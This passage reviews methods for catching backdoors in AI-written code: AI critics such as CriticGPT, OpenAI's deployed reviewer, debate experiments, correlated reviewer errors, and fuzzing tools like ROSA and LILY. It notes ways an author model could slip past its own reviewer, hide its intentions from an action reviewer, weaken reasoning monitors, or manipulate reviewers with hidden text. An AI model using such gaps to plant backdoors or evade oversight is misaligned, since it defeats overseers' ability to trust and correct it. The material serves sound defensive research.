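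Thornton also got good results by giving models the findings of static-analysis tools as hints to verify. Detection reached 96.9%, and the models found 27 of 57 flaws they had previously missed. His test favoured this method, though, because he chose only flaws that such tools could find, and he did not measure whether the hints caused false alarms on clean code.

Checking the claims separately takes an extra request for each review, and it may not help every model. For qwen-plus, the detection rate under false assurances rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. If the same model checks the claims and judges the code, one misunderstanding can cause errors in both steps.

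## AI critics, debate and teams of reviewers

Liu and Gao had a model check an analyser's claims one by one before judging the code. This is a simple form of amplified oversight, in which an overseer gets AI help to judge work it could not judge alone.

AI can help an overseer review code in four main ways. A critic is an AI model that writes comments on faults in the code, and the overseer decides whether the comments are right. In a debate, two models argue about the code in front of a judge. An overseer can also split the review into smaller questions and have a model answer each one. Finally, several reviewers can examine the same code.

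The first three forms depend on it being easier to check a claim about a fault than to find the fault. Most of the reviewers in the experiment by Braz and colleagues never noticed that a program accepted negative quantities. If a critic had pointed this out, the reviewers could have confirmed it in a minute.

The idea goes back to proposals from around 2018. In iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and others developed, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts for AI assistants to answer. Developers then train a new model to give the answers that the person and the assistants reached together, and this model becomes the assistant for harder questions. In recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and others proposed, people rate an AI model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings. Developers use the predictions to train further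 models, which then help people rate the work of more capable ones. Unlike nested oversight, both proposals keep a person as the judge at every step.

### How OpenAI trained a critic

OpenAI tried the first step of recursive reward modelling on realistic code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that OpenAI trained to criticise Python code written by ChatGPT.

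Training had four steps:

1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's answers to insert subtle bugs. They explained each bug as if they had caught it in code review.
2. The same contractors compared four critiques of the altered code. Three came from AI models, and the fourth consisted of the contractor's own explanations. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, such as whether it mentioned the inserted bug, whether it missed anything serious and whether it contained invented faults.
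3. A reward model learned to predict which critiques the contractors would rate highest overall.
4. The critic learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

The contractors' explanations served as an answer key. Without an answer key, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, partly because it is hard to tell whether an obscure complaint about unfamiliar code is valid. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

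OpenAI also added a search at the moment of use. The critic had to quote a passage of the code and comment on it. It wrote several versions, the reward model picked the best two, and the critic continued from those. After four rounds there were 28 candidate critiques, and the program chose the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + k × number of quoted passages

A larger k favours longer critiques, which report more real bugs but also more invented ones. Anyone using the critic can therefore adjust k to balance coverage against false alarms without retraining it. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance was best for their own purpose, improving the ratings used in training.

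### What the critic added

McAleese and colleagues tested the critic on two sets of bugs. Contractors had inserted the bugs in one set. The other set contained errors that ChatGPT had made by itself and that a contractor had already noticed.

On the naturally occurring errors, contractors who did not know where the critiques came from preferred CriticGPT's critique to one written by a person in 62.8% of comparisons. This figure, often rounded to 63%, measures preference rather than the share of errors detected, and 50% would have meant no preference. On the inserted bugs, contractors preferred the model's critiques more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT also caught substantially more of these bugs than people did.

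The contractors in this comparison had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code and consult manuals. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and secondly because they did not know some of the software libraries. They also say that better human reviewers surely exist.

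Larger models missed fewer inserted bugs even without special training. By extending this trend, McAleese and colleagues estimated that ordinary ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to match the critic used without the search. They call the extrapolation naive, and it applies only to the kind of bug the critic was trained on. Still, it suggests that a model specially trained to find faults can match a much larger one at that task, which would help an overseer who faces a large capability gap.

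In another experiment, contractors started their reviews from the critic's comments. They often kept or deleted comments, and less often added their own. These teams wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, but no more complete than the critic's alone. They also reported fewer invented faults than the critic did alone. The contractors mostly removed false alarms, and the critic found most of the bugs.

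The critic also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated as flawless, most of which were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critique, a second contractor did so in 6% of cases. The critic probably pointed out many real errors, but the two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% includes only answers in which the critic reported a problem.

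An early version of the critic made no significant difference to contractors' accuracy on difficult competition problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions passed all the tests, and they could not run the code. McAleese and colleagues suspect the critic did not help because the wrong solutions came from a long search, in which ChatGPT tried each problem many times, while the critic had only one try at each. An author who uses more computation to write code than the critic uses to check it might have the same advantage.

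None of these results measures how well a critic finds backdoors. The contractors inserted bugs, which did not need a trigger and gave nobody secret access. The programs were short and each was in a single piece. The critic also learned not to report several kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, so a critic trained on ordinary mistakes might well learn to ignore signs of a backdoor.

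Asking a model for a critique may nevertheless elicit more of its knowledge than asking for a verdict. OpenAI also trained classifiers to predict only whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. However, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that detailed requests for explanations and corrections can make models report more faults in correct code.

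### From the laboratory to daily use

By late 2025, an AI reviewer was examining every proposed change in OpenAI's internal repositories. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a successor to CriticGPT that can search the whole repository and run code. Both abilities helped a general model find more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms than it did when given only the diff. Special training improved the results further.

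The team deliberately accepted a somewhat lower detection rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. It wanted the reviewer to post only comments with a positive expected value:

value = p × cost saved − cost of checking − (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Here p is the probability that the comment is right. Suppose that a correct comment on an ordinary bug saves two hours, that checking it takes 15 minutes, and that a false alarm wastes another 30 minutes through lost trust and needless work. The comment is then worth posting if p is above 30%. If a correct comment would instead prevent 100 hours of damage, the threshold falls to 0.75%.

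A reviewer tuned for ordinary bugs will therefore not report many weakly supported findings that would be worth investigating if they concerned a backdoor. OpenAI's reviewer accepts instructions for individual repositories, so a team could run it a second time on sensitive files and tell it to report every finding, however weak.

OpenAI's figures from deployment are encouraging but indirect. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of reactions to comments were positive. The first figure doesn't measure the reviewer's precision, because people sometimes ignore a correct comment or follow a wrong one. In a talk with the same title as the post, Trębacz (2025) described several comments on her own code that she had thought were wrong, until an hour of work showed that the model was right. The figures also don't measure how many faults the reviewer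 missed.

The same model reviews code and writes much of it. Trębacz acknowledged that the writer might therefore avoid its own reviewer's checks by default. To watch for this, the team compares reactions to review comments on AI-written and human-written changes. Authors acted on 46% of the comments on changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and on 53% of those on human-written changes. The team concludes that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. But the comparison covers only faults that the reviewer reported, so the percentages would not change if the model overlooked a kind of flaw both when writing and when reviewing.

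Another test by Trębacz and colleagues gives more reason for concern. When they reduced the reviewer's computation, its detection of known faults fell faster on AI-written code than on human code. The faults all came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments that people had confirmed, so the test could not include any that both had missed.

In April 2026, the same team released a reviewer for the actions of Codex, which normally works in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can reach. The reviewer is a separate agent that decides whether Codex may do something outside the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the reviewer approved about 99% of real requests and refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its task. They say it doesn't protect against a model that hides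 its intentions. An agent could write a backdoor entirely inside the sandbox without making any request for the reviewer to judge.

### Smaller questions for the reviewer

One way to help a reviewer is to give it a list of things to check instead of asking whether a change is safe. By July 2026, OpenAI was encouraging teams to write these checks as rules in a file that its reviewer reads along with the code. In OpenAI's own evaluation, the reviewer found 58% of the project-specific faults without the rules and 98% with them (*Custom Code Review Rules in AGENTS.md*, 2026).

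This large gain resembles the improvement in *The Oversight Gap* when researchers told models what to compare. Experienced engineers already knew these rules, so the task was to write them down. Although nobody can write a rule for the exact trick in an unknown backdoor, people can write rules about what the backdoor would have to affect, such as "no change may add another way to log in". A reviewer can check such a rule without guessing the trigger.

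Ordinary software can also supply the questions. In *Beyond Blind Spots*, Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025) tested four AI judges on 100 programs in COBOL, an old language that many companies still use. Alone, the judges found about 45% to 63% of the errors. With hints from a conventional checking program, the best result was 74%. The program's rules came from experts who had studied what the judges tended to miss, so the hints covered known weaknesses. Neither this result nor OpenAI's shows how many false alarms the extra questions would cause on clean code.

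### Debate about backdoored programs

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to judge questions beyond their own ability. If one model makes a false claim, its opponent can point to the weakest step in the argument for it, and the judge only has to judge that step. The proposal relies on false claims being harder to defend than true ones.

Kraak, Lupi and Wilkes tested debate on backdoored code at a hackathon. A large model, Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters, solved problems from APPS and had instructions to insert backdoors. A Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters argued that each solution was malicious, and the large model defended it. Another copy of the small model judged the debate. For comparison, the small model also acted as a monitor that read only the code. Only 73 of the 300 solutions ran properly, of which 34 had backdoors and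 39 did not.

| | Backdoored programs flagged (of 34) | Clean programs flagged (of 39) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 14 (41%) | 14 (36%) | 0.14 |
| Single monitor | 24 (71%) | 28 (72%) | −0.04 |

Kraak and colleagues compared debate with a monitor, and neither method distinguished backdoored programs from clean ones. With debate, the detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 5 percentage points, but with so few programs, chance alone could shift that difference by about 22 points either way. For the monitor, the difference was about −1 point. More backdoors got through with debate, but the judge also flagged only half as many clean programs as the monitor did. These results are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that debate made oversight worse because the more capable model could talk the judge out of a correct suspicion.

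Kraak and colleagues report F1 scores of 45% for debate and 56% for the monitor, but an overseer that flagged all 73 programs without reading them would have scored 64%. The experiment therefore shows that debate made this judge less willing to flag code, and gives no evidence that it changed the judge's ability to recognise a backdoor.

The judge may have been too weak. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the idea that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. Its review of earlier experiments found that debate mostly helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, such as a text the judge could not read. When a weak AI judge could see all the information, debate was not significantly better than asking the judge directly. A code reviewer can usually see all the information too, because the code is available to read.

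### When debate helps on code

A much larger test shows that debate can help a judge who sees all the code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 competition programming problems. A stronger model wrote a solution, and a weaker one judged whether it was correct. In the baseline, the stronger model argued for its solution without an opponent. In the debate, a critic also read the solution and could agree or disagree with it. This is fairer than making the critic attack every solution, because a judge learns little from a critic that always objects.

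The researchers scored the judges by calculating one F1 score for correct solutions and another for wrong ones, and averaging the two. A judge therefore could not do well by giving the same verdict every time. They tested three pairs of models on code:

| Author and critic | Judge | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
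| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |

Only the first change was statistically significant, and it shrank to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions. Debate also helped two pairs of models on logic puzzles, by 14.0 and 15.7 points. In the three successful pairs, the judges accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting noticeably more correct ones, so their judgement had improved, unlike in the small test on backdoors.

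Elasky and colleagues found that debate worked only when the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairs. Without a critic, the gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and tended to summarise the arguments instead. The study covered only five pairs of models, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

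However, they do explain the result on backdoors. In that test, the critic and the judge were copies of the same small model, so the critic was no more capable than the judge. The judge also had to choose between explanations that it could not test by running the code.

Almost all the benefit of debate came from the critic's first message. Judges gave the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Judges given a second adviser who also argued for the solution still did worse than judges who saw a debate, so the critic's independent check seems to have mattered more than the extra discussion. For a code reviewer, this suggests a short procedure of one critique followed by one careful check.

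The solutions in this experiment contained unintentional mistakes, and the same model wrote and critiqued them. That would be a poor setup if the model were suspected of planting backdoors, because it would have to expose its own work. A weaker model that people trust more might find nothing that the judge would miss. Special training could make such a model more useful, since CriticGPT matched the estimated performance of a much larger model at finding inserted bugs.

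### Two reviewers who each miss half

A team can also have a second reviewer examine the same code. This helps less if the two reviewers miss the same backdoors.

Suppose that each reviewer misses half of the backdoors, and that a change is blocked if either one flags it. If their mistakes are independent, the second reviewer catches half of what the first one missed, and 25% get past both. In general, if both have a miss rate m and their misses have a correlation r, then:

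share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

A correlation of 0 means that the two reviewers' misses are independent, and a correlation of 1 means that they miss exactly the same backdoors. If each reviewer misses half of the backdoors (m = 50%) and the correlation is r = 0.6, both miss 25% + 15% = 40% of them. The second reviewer therefore catches only a fifth of the backdoors that the first one misses.

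Adding more reviewers of the same kind may not solve this. Such a correlation could arise if the reviewers all succeed or all fail together on 60% of backdoors and make independent mistakes on the rest. They would then all miss half of that 60%, so at least 30% of all backdoors would get through, however many reviewers were added. Each extra reviewer would also add false alarms.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from the same family are closer to the worst case for correlated errors, because they share training data and design. Without a separate specification of what the code should do, the second model can only compare the code with itself. The shared data and design are a good reason to expect some correlation, but they don't show how much.

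*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or basic design. More accurate models also tend to make the same errors. On one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, and most of the questions were multiple choice, so it doesn't mean that the correlation in the formula above is 0.6. But the findings do suggest that two excellent reviewers may be more alike in what they miss than two weak ones.

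Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured this more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 had written ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. In one comparison, a fresh session of Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 (56.7%), while two fresh sessions of Claude together found only 64 (42.7%).

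Claude and GPT-5.4 missed 65 of the same errors. If their mistakes had been independent, we would expect about 54, so the models tended to miss the same errors even though they came from different companies. The correlation between their misses was about 0.3.

The mixed pair may have done better mainly because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. On the items that allowed a comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that chance could explain. On the code alone, GPT-5.4 had no clear advantage over Claude. A second review by Claude in the same conversation was significantly worse than a review in a new conversation, so asking a reviewer to look again is not a good substitute for a second reviewer.

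These results call for caution because Song could not check the records of the Claude reviews against the model's original answers, and because a program decided which errors each review had found by comparing locations and keywords. The errors were also not backdoors. Someone planting a backdoor might increase the correlation more than an honest author would, because a backdoor that deceives one copy of a model will probably deceive another.

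Teams should therefore prefer reviewers that work differently from one another, such as a person, a model from another company and a conventional checking tool. An overseer can also read the reasoning that the author model writes before its code. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this reasoning is less useful for monitoring in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessor, based largely on tests in which researchers told the model to evade its monitors.

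### Whether people should still review code

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argues in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that most code changes no longer need a human reviewer. He says AI agents can find defects, enforce a consistent style and explain changes to colleagues more cheaply than people can. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a responsible person.

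His strongest argument is against the usual compromise, in which an agent writes the code and a person must approve it. He expects approval to become a formality, because the code looks right, the tests pass and nobody has time to examine it properly. Human review would then slow the work without making it safer. Evidence from the firm that He and colleagues studied gives his argument some support, since each reviewer there had twice as many changes to review and commented on a shrinking share of them. Some teams have already gone further. In OpenAI's *Harness engineering*, a team describes having Codex write the code and then review its own changes.

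Monperrus presents no new data, and his evidence is mostly about other tasks. For example, he cites the rapid progress of agents on SWE-bench, a test in which they fix reported problems in real projects. Someone has already noticed and described those problems, whereas an agent looking for a backdoor starts without knowing whether one exists or what it looks like.

He also describes agents' reviews as consistent and even deterministic, meaning that the same code always gets the same result. Song's three rounds of fresh Claude reviews found 56, 37 and 29 of the same 150 errors. Part of that variation may come from how Song matched comments to errors, but the results are hard to reconcile with a deterministic reviewer.

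Monperrus himself considers several objections, including the risk that a model reviewing code will miss the same flaws it tends to produce. He proposes requiring agreement among several independent agents and using models that specialise in security. But the calculation for two reviewers shows how much the benefit depends on independence, and running several agents does not make them independent. He also acknowledges that text hidden in a change could manipulate an AI reviewer, and that nobody has fully solved this problem.

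*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei, Adams and Zou, 2026) examined 1.02 million reviewed changes in 207 GitHub projects between May 2022 and February 2026, and found that faster review with AI agents was not automatically better review. Trębacz has seen people at OpenAI begin to treat the AI reviewer's approval as proof that code is safe. This could remove human scepticism even where a person still has to approve the change.

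How much a human reviewer helps depends on how many of the backdoors missed by the AI reviewer they catch. Suppose the AI reviewer catches 90% of backdoors and the person catches 50%. If their mistakes are independent, adding the person halves the share that gets through, from 10% to 5%. If the person catches only backdoors that the AI reviewer also catches, the share stays at 10%. A much weaker reviewer can therefore still be valuable, but only if they look at the code in their own way. Someone who first reads the AI reviewer's approval is less likely to do that.

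Monperrus is probably right that having a tired person approve every routine change provides little protection. But this is a better reason to give human reviewers fewer changes than to remove them, especially since the usual evidence for AI reviewers concerns honest mistakes rather than deliberate backdoors. People could still review high-risk changes, recording their own verdict before they see the agent's. They could also review a random sample of the changes that agents have accepted. The sample would rarely contain a backdoor, but its ordinary bugs would show whether people still catch problems that agents miss.

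## Finding backdoors by running the program

A second check helps most when it works differently from the first, and running a program is very different from reading it. A backdoor that looks innocent in the source code still has to act when triggered, and a computer can record what it does. The main difficulty is creating the conditions that trigger it.

### Generating the inputs

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for signs of trouble, such as crashes. The first fuzzers fed random data to standard utilities to see which ones crashed. Most modern fuzzers use feedback. They start from a few example inputs and make small random changes to them. Whenever a changed input makes the program run code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps that input and changes it further.

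Feedback makes many rare triggers much easier to find. A million random tests would have about one chance in 4,300 of triggering the backdoor that responds to a single value of a 32-bit number. According to *ROSA*, modern fuzzers can split the comparison against such a value into single-byte comparisons. The fuzzer can detect when it has one byte right, because the program then goes on to the next comparison. A 32-bit number has four bytes with 256 possible values each, so once the fuzzer is changing the right part of the input, it needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses if it tries the values in turn, instead of up to 4.29 billion.

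Fuzzing has an excellent record of finding accidental flaws. Kokkonis and colleagues report that OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service for open-source projects, had helped fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects by August 2023. But fuzzers usually look for crashes, and a competently written backdoor doesn't crash the program. A fuzzer could trigger the backdoor and record nothing unusual, so it needs a way to detect backdoors other than crashes.

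### Watching system calls

To open a file, send data over a network or start another program, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the operating system. A backdoor that gives someone access to the machine has to make system calls too, and a monitoring tool can record them.

The ROSA tool reports a possible backdoor when two inputs that a program should treat alike lead to different system calls. The ROSA paper's example is sudo, a Unix program that lets one user run a command as another. Every wrong password should produce an error message. If one wrong password starts the command instead, sudo will make different system calls.

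ROSA has to estimate which inputs the program should treat alike. It first collects a range of typical inputs in a short fuzzing run. During a much longer run, it compares the program's system calls on each new input with those on a similar input from the collection. This works only if the first run ends before it hits the trigger, and the right length for that run differs from program to program.

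ROSA does not need the source code. In tests, it found all 17 backdoors, seven of them authentic, in an hour and a half on average. A person had to check about seven suspicious behaviours per program. Stringer, a competing tool that looks for suspicious text stored in the program, was faster but found only four of the backdoors and raised 44 times as many false alarms.

### Comparing a program with its previous version

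An hour and a half of fuzzing and seven manual checks are acceptable before a company installs new software on its routers, but too much for every change to a busy project. Kokkonis and colleagues therefore built LILY, which needs only ten minutes of fuzzing because it can use the program's previous version. It works in three steps:

1. LILY learns what is normal. It runs the new version on inputs saved from fuzzing earlier versions, and records which types of system call each input causes. It uses the new version because an honest change may add a system call to ordinary operations, and that call should count as normal.
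2. It fuzzes the new version. If an input causes a set of system-call types that matches none of the normal sets, LILY runs the same input on the previous version. It reports a possible backdoor only if the previous version does not produce the same set.
3. It looks for the responsible lines. It works out which of the changed lines ran on the suspicious input, and traces the unusual system calls back to the code that made them. The report gives these lines along with the input, so that a reviewer can repeat the result.

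In the vsFTPd case, the fuzzer eventually generated a username containing the smiley face. This caused a combination of system calls that none of the saved inputs had caused and that the previous release did not produce. The two releases differed by 1,407 lines in five files. LILY narrowed these down to seven lines in one file. Those lines accepted a network connection and started a command line, so a reviewer could quickly see what the backdoor did.

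### Results of the ten-minute runs

Kokkonis and colleagues tested LILY on 13 open-source programs. They used 432 safe commits (individual recorded changes) and 50 safe releases (each combining many commits). They also made 13 backdoored commits and 50 backdoored releases. Three of the 13 backdoors came from real attacks, including those on vsFTPd and PHP. Because fuzzing is partly random, they repeated each test 20 times.

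| | Commits | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 233 of 260 runs (90%) | 828 of 1,000 runs (83%) |
| False-alarm rate | 17 of 8,640 runs (0.2%) | 43 of 1,000 runs (4.3%) |
| False-alarm rate if LILY flags all unusual behaviour | 14% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate if LILY flags all new behaviour | 10% | 58% |

Requiring behaviour to be both unusual and new removes most false alarms. If the two conditions raised false alarms on commits independently, both would raise one in about 1.4% of runs, but LILY's actual false alarm rate was 0.2%, partly because the same input has to meet both conditions.

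The 4.3% false-alarm rate is uncertain, even though it comes from 1,000 runs, because the test covered just 50 different releases. Two releases of the sound library libsndfile caused 40 of the 43 false alarms because LILY flagged them every time. On the other 48 releases, it raised three false alarms in 960 runs. The true rate could easily be half or twice as high.

LILY found every backdoor in at least one of its 20 runs, but it found some much more often than others. For releases of the image library libpng, it succeeded in only 39% of runs. Kokkonis and colleagues attribute this to old fuzzing harnesses, the small programs that feed generated inputs to the software. Five independent runs at that rate would have about a 91% chance of catching the backdoor. On safe commits, five runs would raise the false-alarm rate to at most about 1%. But extending single runs to up to an hour improved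 detection only slightly, so repeated runs may also help less than this calculation suggests.

### One backdoored release in 1,000

If one release in 1,000 contained a backdoor, then out of 100,000 releases, LILY would flag 83 of the 100 backdoored ones and about 4,300 of the 99,900 clean ones, a precision of about 1.9%. At the same base rate, precision for commits would be about 31%, because the false-alarm rate is much lower.

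A precision of 1.9% means about 52 false alarms for each backdoor found. This would be impractical if someone had to read a whole release after each alarm, since the releases in the test typically differed from their predecessors by more than 100,000 lines. But LILY's reports averaged no more than 12 lines for any of the programs. At 12 lines each, the reports for 52 false alarms and one real backdoor would total about 640 lines. That is less than half the length of an average update to vsFTPd, which had the smallest updates of the 13 programs.

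The comparison somewhat favours LILY, because Kokkonis and colleagues measured the reports on backdoored releases, and a false alarm caused by a large reorganisation of the code could produce a longer report. A reviewer may also have to read the surrounding code to understand a few suspicious lines. Even so, the burden of a false alarm depends on how long it takes to dismiss, and a report that gives the exact input and the responsible lines should make this much quicker.

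### What LILY can't detect

LILY detects only backdoors that the new version introduces. If the previous version already contains the backdoor, both versions behave the same way and LILY treats the input as safe. Kokkonis and colleagues recommend auditing a project once with ROSA before relying on LILY for later changes.

Fuzzing also can't find backdoors in code it doesn't run. Across 337 commits that changed code, it covered only about 32% of the lines on average, mostly because the harnesses were incomplete. With up-to-date harnesses, coverage was nearly complete. LILY found each of the 13 backdoors at least once, so the fuzzer could reach all of them. The 90% detection rate therefore applies only to reachable backdoors, and the rate for all backdoors is probably lower.

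Some backdoors can do harm without unusual system calls. The backdoors in the study by Engels and colleagues made a program print a wrong answer to a puzzle, which takes the same system calls as printing a right one. LILY would probably have missed these backdoors even if the fuzzer had found the trigger. For programs where a wrong result could do serious harm, such as software that calculates payments, a team also needs tests that compare the results themselves.

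Deliberate interference can also weaken LILY. In one test, it cut detection to about half. A stricter mode restored detection but raised the false alarm rate to 3% for commits and 18% for releases. Kokkonis and colleagues suggest using the stricter mode on a random sample of changes.

Their benchmark has its own limits, since they developed it themselves and 10 of its 13 backdoors were artificial. They have not yet tried LILY on a live project, where the harnesses, changes and attackers might all be different.

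### AI agents and compiled programs

Grabowski and colleagues at Quesma built the BinaryAudit benchmark to test whether AI agents can find backdoors in programs available only as machine code. They added backdoors to four open-source network programs, including a web server and a remote login program, and removed the function names and other labels from the compiled code. In most tasks, the agent had to give the location of the function containing the backdoor, so it could not pass just by guessing that a backdoor existed.

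The agents could use tools such as Ghidra, a US National Security Agency program that turns machine code back into something like source code. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result, 49%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 44%. Most models had high false-alarm rates. Grabowski and colleagues describe the backdoors as relatively obvious and easy for a skilled person to find.

Claude Opus 4.5 found a backdoor in a web server in five minutes. It searched the server's libraries for anything that could start other programs, found a match, identified the function that used it and confirmed that the server called that function. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the backdoor in another program, even though it found the right function and saw that it ran a command. It assumed that this was part of a legitimate feature and never checked where the command came from. The command came from a network message that anyone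 could send.

One participant in the review experiment by Braz and colleagues made a similar assumption about the weak password protection. Claude could have settled the question by watching the program run, but only with an input that made the program execute the command.

Quesma has since published scores for 26 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview matched the 49%. GPT-5.2-Codex came close with no false alarms at its highest reasoning setting, but found only 9% of the backdoors at its ordinary setting. The newer GPT-5.4 did worse, with 2% to 18% depending on the setting, so a later release is not always better at detecting backdoors. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, too few to show that a model with no false alarms would raise almost none in practice.

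The best score Quesma recorded rose from 21% for a model released in March 2025 to 49% for one released in February 2026, where its record ends. Much more capable models have appeared since and could score a good deal higher. However, *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), which introduces a benchmark published in August, found that AI agents still struggled with compiled code despite strong security skills on source code.

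AI models may do better when a whole program is malicious. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files for malware, had an AI model analyse 9,981 new Mac programs. The model flagged 164 of them, while more than 70 conventional antivirus products together flagged 67. Thirty of the files flagged by one of those products were false alarms. Nobody knows how many of the 9,981 programs were malicious, so these results don't give a detection rate. Finding malware is also a different task from finding a dozen malicious lines in an otherwise legitimate program.

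### Thousands of accidental flaws

AI models look far more impressive at finding accidental flaws. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source libraries (The Hacker News, *Claude Opus 4.6 Finds 500+ High-Severity Flaws Across Major Open-Source Libraries*, 2026). In a two-week project with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, the same model scanned nearly 6,000 files. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, and 22 of the bugs counted as vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of those as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in Firefox in 2025.

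Later models found many more. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the model found 271 security bugs, which were fixed in a single Firefox release. Mozilla rated 180 of them high-severity. Some were 15 or 20 years old, so years of human review and fuzzing had missed them. In November, OpenAI announced that its cyber model had found and patched nearly 1,000 security issues in the Linux kernel, although people were already discussing a third of them publicly (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*).

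Some of these flaws resemble backdoors in that they don't crash the program. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) describes NOVA, a system from the security company Palo Alto Networks that reported 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects. Only 8% were of the kinds that fuzzers usually find. Many of the others were missing permission checks. But Palo Alto Networks had not named any of the affected projects, so nobody outside the company could verify the results.

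The same problem affects some of Anthropic's figures. In May, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found an estimated 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 and judged 90.6% valid but only 62.4% serious. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that Anthropic had not released enough detail and that developers had fixed almost none of the flaws. According to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, Anthropic's public record lists 1,596 vulnerabilities reported and 97 fixed.

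### From accidental flaws to planted backdoors

These successes are encouraging for backdoor detection to the extent that it needs the same skills as finding vulnerabilities. Both tasks require a model to follow data through a program, understand what the code should do and construct an input that makes it do something else. If a backdoor takes the form of an ordinary vulnerability, a model that finds such vulnerabilities may find it without determining whether it was deliberate.

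But we can't calculate a model's detection rate from the number of flaws it finds alone. If a model finds 200 of a browser's 1,000 flaws, this is a great success for the browser's developers. If one of the 1,000 is a planted backdoor that is as hard to find as the rest, the model still has an 80% chance of missing it. Mythos Preview's 90.6% is its precision on the flaws that reviewers assessed, so it doesn't measure how many flaws the model missed either.

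A comparison by the security company Echo suggests that single models miss many issues. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source projects. Removing duplicates and false positives left 121 potential issues. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two, and one by all three.

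On average, each model therefore found 48 of the 121 issues, or 39%. If all 121 are real, the models' average detection rate is at most 39%, and it is lower if all three missed any others. If the models found issues independently and were equally good at it, the small overlap between them would imply about 300 issues in total and a detection rate of about 16%. This calculation fits the data well, since it predicts that about 101 issues would be found by only one model, 19 by two and one by all three. The estimate is still rough, because some issues are surely harder to find than others and the models may specialise in different kinds.

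In the work with open-source libraries, Claude Opus 4.6 also looked at past fixes to find similar accidental bugs that nobody had corrected. This method may not find a newly planted backdoor, because there may be no past fix for anything like it.

Claude Opus 4.6 did very well on Firefox but found only half of the backdoors in BinaryAudit. The difference might arise only because the model had source code for Firefox and machine code for BinaryAudit, so the comparison doesn't show that planted backdoors are harder to find than accidental flaws. To find out whether they are, someone would have to test the same model on both kinds of flaws in the same source code.

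An overseer checking a new change also has less code to search than someone checking a whole browser, because the backdoor has to be in the change or the code it affects. Mozilla plans to have its system scan changes before they are added to Firefox, and expects this to work at least as well as scanning whole files.

### Reading and running together

Mozilla's experience is the best evidence that AI reviewers do better when they can run code. In its early experiments, models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read high-risk code without running it, and raised too many false alarms to be practical. In the newer system, an agent that suspects a bug writes and runs a test case, and discards the suspicion if it can't reproduce the bug. Anthropic also found that Claude works best when it can check its work with a trusted tool, and used such tools in the Firefox project.

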